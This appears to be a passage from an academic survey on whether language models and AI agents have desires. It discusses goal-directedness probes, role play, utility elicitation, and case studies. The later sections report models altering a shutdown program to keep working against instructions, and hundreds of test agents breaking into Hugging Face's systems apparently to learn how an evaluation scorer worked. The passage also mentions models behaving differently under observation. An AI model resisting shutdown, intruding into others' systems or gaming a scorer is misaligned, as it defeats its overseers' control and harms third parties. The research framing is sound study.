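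Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to detect whether a system pursues any goals at all. They ask how much more likely a policy is to result from training on a randomly chosen reward function than from picking a policy at random. In one test they generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, and solved half of them. They then used a classifier to distinguish the solutions from random policies. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which the solutions did less than the random policies.

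To compare sparse and dense training signals in language models, the researchers trained versions of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring either one randomly chosen token in each answer or all of them. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model by their internal activity, and it also worked on versions trained on a different set of problems. It placed models scored on ten tokens between the other two.

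Xu and Rivera chose sparse signals because an agent that is rarely rewarded has to look further ahead. But scoring one random token does not obviously require a language model to look ahead, so their classifier may detect a by-product of the scoring method. Rajcic and Søgaard add that such internal methods, like behavioural ones, cannot distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object more broadly to looking for wants and beliefs inside a network. Researchers usually list what a belief or desire does, then look for an internal state that does those things. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to rule out alternatives. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states guide what she does, and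 a probe that separates true sentences from false ones might respond to either. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the evidence or the stakes and see what happens.

They similarly argue that even perfect access to a network might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its desires, because having a desire involves responding in certain ways across many situations. In an example they borrow from neuroscience, nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Biologists have to see birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute.

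The maze study supports much of this objection. Mini and colleagues knew what to look for because they had watched the mouse choose between the cheese and the corner, and they judged their edits by where the mouse went. But internal evidence is not redundant, because the activity of the channels suggested that the mouse had registered cheese it did not pursue, which its route did not suggest.

Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, but they want investigators to study behaviour first. For a language model, they propose varying its training, its standing instructions, the requests it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can see. They acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If it does, varying the tests may show only how it behaves under observation, and investigators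 would need other evidence, perhaps from inside the model, to know this.

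## What language models and AI agents are said to want

The same language model can help one user with a tax form, play chess against another and write a fictional murderer's dialogue for a third. Someone who says the model wants something may be referring to the trained network, the character whose words it is writing, or one running copy with its own instructions and conversation. This ambiguity did not arise for the mouse, which had only one task and played no characters.

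### Whose want it would be

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, considers what would have the beliefs and desires attributed to a chatbot. He sets aside the abstract model, such as GPT-4 as a type, because an abstract thing has no causal power of its own. He assumes the agent is a physical copy of the model on a server, but allows that there might be a case for treating each chat session as a separate agent.

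For a language model, the history h in π(a | h) is all the text so far, including any instructions from the developer, and the action a is the next token. If a conversation opens with some text c, the copy that receives it follows π(a | c, h′), where h′ is whatever comes later. Every copy has the same weights, but copies with different openings have different dispositions, so a functional account can attribute different wants to them. A copy instructed to play chess may want to win, while a copy that is writing a poem does not. It makes sense to attribute a want to the network as a whole only if its copies pursue the same thing under a wide range of openings. Gaining users' approval would be a better candidate than winning at chess if copies sought it in almost every conversation.

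If a chatbot is playing a character, it is harder still to say what the chatbot wants. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part, and illustrate this with twenty questions. A person who plays the game picks an object and keeps it in mind, but a chatbot may not pick one. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different one.

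A character's motives can be open in the same way. Suppose a model is writing a story in which a butler lies to the police. When asked why, he might say on one run that he is protecting the countess and on another that he is protecting himself. If the network gives the two answers equal probability, even someone who knew everything about the network would find no fact about the butler's motive at that point in the story. His motive is indeterminate, not just underdetermined, but this indeterminacy concerns the butler and not the network.

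An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want Duncan dead, and he puts the dagger down when the play ends. For a model, we can similarly check whether a character's aims affect anything outside the story. If a copy that plays a thief only writes lines about stealing, the thief's greed explains only those lines. But if the copy has access to a real bank account and takes whatever steps it believes will empty it, it satisfies Smith's formula for wanting the money, even if it is playing a character.

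### One desire or many

Frankish adopts Dennett's standard because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac had married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that an imaginary admirer called Sally should visit Berdychiv to see the town where he had married. Anyone who takes ChatGPT to believe that Balzac married in Berdychiv can predict all these answers. Frankish concludes that it has this belief and millions of others, although on another trial it answered Paris.

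Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires. People usually speak because they want to inform, warn or comfort someone. On Dennett's method, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish cannot see what need informing people would meet for a system that does not sustain or reproduce itself. He therefore attributes only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by human standards, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. Any other desire the model has, such as to produce a particular sentence, serves the desire to play.

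One could instead say that the model wants to predict the next word, since most of its training rewarded that, but Frankish argues that this goal would be useless for predicting what the model will say. To work out from it what ChatGPT would say about Balzac, we would have to attribute to the model many detailed beliefs about which words follow which.

Frankish's argument from needs is weaker on an action-based theory, since neither Smith's formula nor Stalnaker's mentions needs. If a model kept looking for ways to tell a user about a danger after its first message failed to arrive, it would be disposed to warn the user, whether or not the warning benefited the model. Frankish also argues that, since people's speech is connected to a great deal of other behaviour, we shouldn't interpret them as merely playing the chat game. Some AI agents now have other behaviour too. Goldstein and Levinstein,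 in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), describe coding agents that divide a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. By Frankish's reasoning, such behaviour could justify attributing more desires to these agents than the one he allows a chatbot.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, set out three standards an interpretationist can use to judge how well beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour. The explanation should make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts little, because nobody can tell independently when an apple wants to fall. "She wants coffee" predicts more, suggesting that she will go and buy some, lose interest after several cups, and perhaps want coffee again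 tomorrow.

They think interpretationists have a case for treating language models more like the coffee drinker than the apple. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. A full account of the network's calculations would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to make this prediction. Attributing beliefs to the model can still explain its answers when some of them are wrong. A model that invents a job at Harvard for Lu may go on to give Lu an office in Cambridge, which makes sense if it believes its own invention. If its answers about everything were radically inconsistent, an interpretationist would deny that it had any beliefs.

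Most of these examples concern belief. Lederman and Mahowald come closer to desire. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. It described the life of the French revolutionary Robespierre and called him "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if the person who introduces it intends it to. Either the model had such an intention, or the theory needs changing, or the name refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have intentions. But it would be an intention to use a name in one reply, which tells us very little about what else the model might work towards.

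In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much stronger conclusion that language models are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what users observe every day, such as ChatGPT answering when someone asks for the capital of France. They argue that answering is an action, that actions are evidence of intentions, and that intentions come with goals.

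They insist that they are not functionalists. They claim that behaving this way is strong evidence of having a goal, not that it is what having a goal consists in. A man who stands over a corpse with a knife may be innocent, but we still suspect him. So they are not troubled by Block's machine with its stored conversations, which shows only that this kind of evidence could mislead us.

They also consider the objection that a system without pleasure or displeasure can't have desires. They answer that people sometimes want things dispassionately, as when Dever wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having run it. Another answer is to count whatever state motivates the system as pleasure. Their reply to a critic who still insists on felt pleasure is that models have desires and so must feel pleasure. This last reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who wasn't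 already confident that models have desires. A critic who is surer that models feel nothing can conclude instead that they have no desires.

Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that answering a question is evidence of a goal, the answer doesn't indicate which goal the model has. A model that answers "Paris" may want to inform the user, please the user or make a good move in the chat game.

### Unstable behaviour

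Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in wording can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as means to one goal. They suggest two replies and leave the question open.

One reply is that every session creates a new agent with its own wants. This fits the notation above and lets us say that a chess-playing copy really is trying to win. But then finding a want in one conversation gives us no reason to expect it in the next, and people who deploy a model for millions of users need to know what to expect.

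The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. This could predict a good deal if we can say in advance what will please someone. Suppose a user is sure that a battle took place in 1815, and the model has the information that it took place in 1813. A model that wants to please will be inclined to agree with the user, while one that wants to play Frankish's game, which has a rule about truthfulness, will be inclined to correct the mistake. But if we are willing to say after a correction that people are pleased to learn things, then "it wants to please" fits either response and predicts no more than the claim that a falling apple desires the ground.

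Beliefs and wants are as hard to separate in language models as they were in the mouse. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had previously played as responder. It might have come to care more about the other player, or to expect that people reject low offers. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by requiring the responder to accept. A model that had raised its offer only to avoid rejection should then lower it.

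Goldstein and Levinstein raise three further difficulties for attributing wants to AI agents. A user's prompt sets the agent's goals, the agent typically starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training, standing instructions and users' requests all influence it with no clear order of priority. On an action-based theory, the first difficulty is the least serious, because an employee can want a project to succeed even if her manager chose it. The lack of memory limits how long a want can last, but the agent can still have the want during a session. The mixture of influences is more serious, because the agent may have a patchwork of tendencies, like the mouse with two shards, and a phrase like "satisfy the user's request" may describe only some of what it does.

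### Choices between described outcomes

Some researchers have tried to measure what models want by offering them choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed them to models in pairs and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would split its choices evenly and count as indifferent between the two outcomes.

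They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time. No set of utilities will fit well if a model often prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

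Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested formed such a circle, and the value of a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about a related kind of test, surveys that compare language models' values with those of different cultures. The models' answers changed a great deal with the format of the questions. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and telling models to answer from a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects.

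The two results are compatible, partly because averages can be consistent even when individual answers are not. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time when x comes first and 50 per cent when x comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses x 70 per cent of the time, the same as a model that does so in either order. The two models would have the same fitted utilities but would behave differently for a user who always listed x first. Mazeika and colleagues found that their utilities stayed fairly stable when they changed the wording or the language. That is better evidence than coherence in a single format, though it still comes from one kind of question.

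Coherent choices also don't show that a model is disposed to bring about what it chooses. On Smith's formula, answering "B" would express a want for outcome B only if the model believed that answering this way made B more likely. It has little reason to believe that, because its answer only puts a letter on a screen. A historian could consistently rank 500 outcomes by Queen Victoria's preferences without being inclined to bring any of them about. A model trained on human writing might likewise have learned a consistent ranking, or the ranking a certain sort of assistant would give, and report it when asked.

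Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this objection by also asking open questions that did not list the options. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the two-option format produced the ranking, but it does not show that the models pursue the outcomes they name.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did. The models moved around a virtual environment and chose conversation topics, and in some conditions a choice brought a cost or a reward. Stated preferences and behaviour often agreed, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being were inconsistent across small changes to the prompt.

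The agreement is some evidence of a disposition to act, at least where acting is easy. An action-based theorist would also want to know whether a model would find new routes to its preferred topic when the usual one was blocked. A model that failed might have the desire but lack the skill, and capability-adjusted scores are meant to separate the two. To test the more alarming result about lives, a tester could give an agent a simulated budget for medical aid, leave nationality out of its instructions, and see where it sent the money. If it spent equally on Americans and Japanese, its answers to the paired questions would be a poor guide to what it would do with real money.

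### Models that resisted being switched off

In a much-discussed set of experiments, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, examined models' behaviour instead of their stated preferences. It gave models simple mathematics problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, a notice warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. Some models altered the shutdown program and carried on. In an early round, OpenAI's model o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that several newer models also interfered with the shutdown, one of them in up to 97 per cent of runs under some conditions.

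Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that ambiguous instructions, rather than a desire to survive, could explain why these models interfered with the shutdown. The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but no instruction about which took priority. The models' written reasoning was mostly about completing the task. When the researchers changed the instructions to give allowing the shutdown priority over the remaining problems, the models stopped interfering.

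This is good evidence that the ambiguity mattered in the original experiment, but it doesn't prove that the models had no desire to keep running. Portia wants a Porsche but doesn't buy it, because she wants even more to avoid ruin. A model might similarly want to keep running but want more strongly to obey a clear order. If so, its desire to keep running was weak enough for a one-sentence instruction to override it.

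Palisade found that some models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. They interfered more when the prompt suggested that their survival was at stake. A desire to survive would explain this, since a model would have more reason to resist if it believed it would never run again. Role play would also explain it, because talk of a machine's final shutdown resembles the start of many stories in which the machine fights back.

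A more direct way to distinguish the motives is to change what the shutdown would prevent. The table shows the behaviour to expect from a model with only one of these motives.

| Motive | Shutdown comes after the last problem | Shutdown affects only another computer, which supplies the problems | Instructions clearly put the shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep running | Resists | Does not resist | Resists |
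| To finish the problems | Does not resist | Resists | Resists |
| To follow whichever instruction matters more | Does not resist | Resists if it thinks the problems matter more | Does not resist |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's change is in the last column. It separates following instructions from the other two motives, but it can't tell whether a model wants to keep running or wants to finish, as the first two changes would. A model might also have more than one of these motives, so a tester would need to measure how often it resisted in each condition, not just whether it ever did.

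An operator has reason to worry about all three, because the shutdown has been disabled even if the model only wanted to finish some arithmetic. But the remedies differ. Clearer instructions should be enough for a model that is trying to follow them, but a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake might look for ways around any instruction.

### What an anecdote can establish

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the earlier researchers were too ready to attribute human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were testing. It argues that some research on scheming has the same faults.

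In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned some signs, saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Some people took this as a new name she had invented, but she might equally have noticed some water and then a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made.

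A transcript in which a model appears to plot against its operators is an anecdote, like Washoe's two signs. To interpret it, we need to know how often the model does this, whether it also does it when it has nothing to gain, and what researchers said beforehand would count as plotting. The shutdown experiments are better than an anecdote by these standards because Palisade counted its runs and varied its prompts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried clearer instructions, which is the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues find too rare.

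The comparison also raises a problem for Cappelen and Dever, who rely on people being generally excellent at detecting minds. Nim's teachers had that ability, and they spent far more time with him than most users spend with a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point about ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. A person who talked to such a program for an hour might be sure that it had beliefs and desires, but would be wrong, because a description of its stored responses explains its behaviour better.

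Scepticism can also go too far. Cappelen and Dever point out that young children give irrelevant answers, make things up and wander off mid-conversation, yet nobody concludes that they have no minds. Terrace decided that Nim was not using grammar, but he thought that Nim signed mainly to get food and other things he liked. The evidence that Nim lacked language was therefore also quite good evidence that he had wants, though simpler ones than people had hoped to find.

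### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk investigated the agents' behaviour for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and published their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that it seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by a plan to steal the answers.

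Levine instead writes that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, and that another AI agent, not a human, had supplied this goal.

The two descriptions are compatible if hacking the site was a means of learning about the scorer. Someone who wants to get into an office to read a file there has both goals. Levine doesn't claim that the agents wanted to hack the site for its own sake. The investigators' conclusion also doesn't settle what the agents ultimately wanted, since an agent might want to understand a scorer in order to get a high score, find out what the task required, or solve a puzzle.

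The motive may also have varied between agents. The agent that proposed the attack may have had the scorer in mind, while some others may have joined mainly because another agent asked them to. In the notation used earlier, the proposal became part of their history h, and they may have had no inclination to attack anything until they read it. The want would then belong to particular running copies of the network, and we could attribute to the network itself only a disposition to take up such a proposal. About 500 agents did not take it up.

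Levine's account of the incident summarises the METR and Redwood report, so it can't independently confirm the report's findings. According to Levine, the investigators relied on readable transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to carry out the attack. Such transcripts are better evidence of motive than an explanation requested afterwards, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do. But a model can write down a reason that isn't what drives its behaviour. Levine also warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would leave investigators with less to read.

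We also cannot treat the 700 agents as 700 independent cases, because they exchanged messages. The same explanation in hundreds of transcripts might have spread from a single source.

A controlled repetition in a closed simulation could test both descriptions. Experimenters would tell half of the agents exactly how the scorer worked, and would show another agent's proposal to attack to only some of the agents in each half. If agents who already understood the scorer were less likely to join the attack, that would support the view that the attack was a means to understanding the scorer. If they joined as readily as the others, but only after seeing the proposal, their motive probably had more to do with the proposal than with the scorer.
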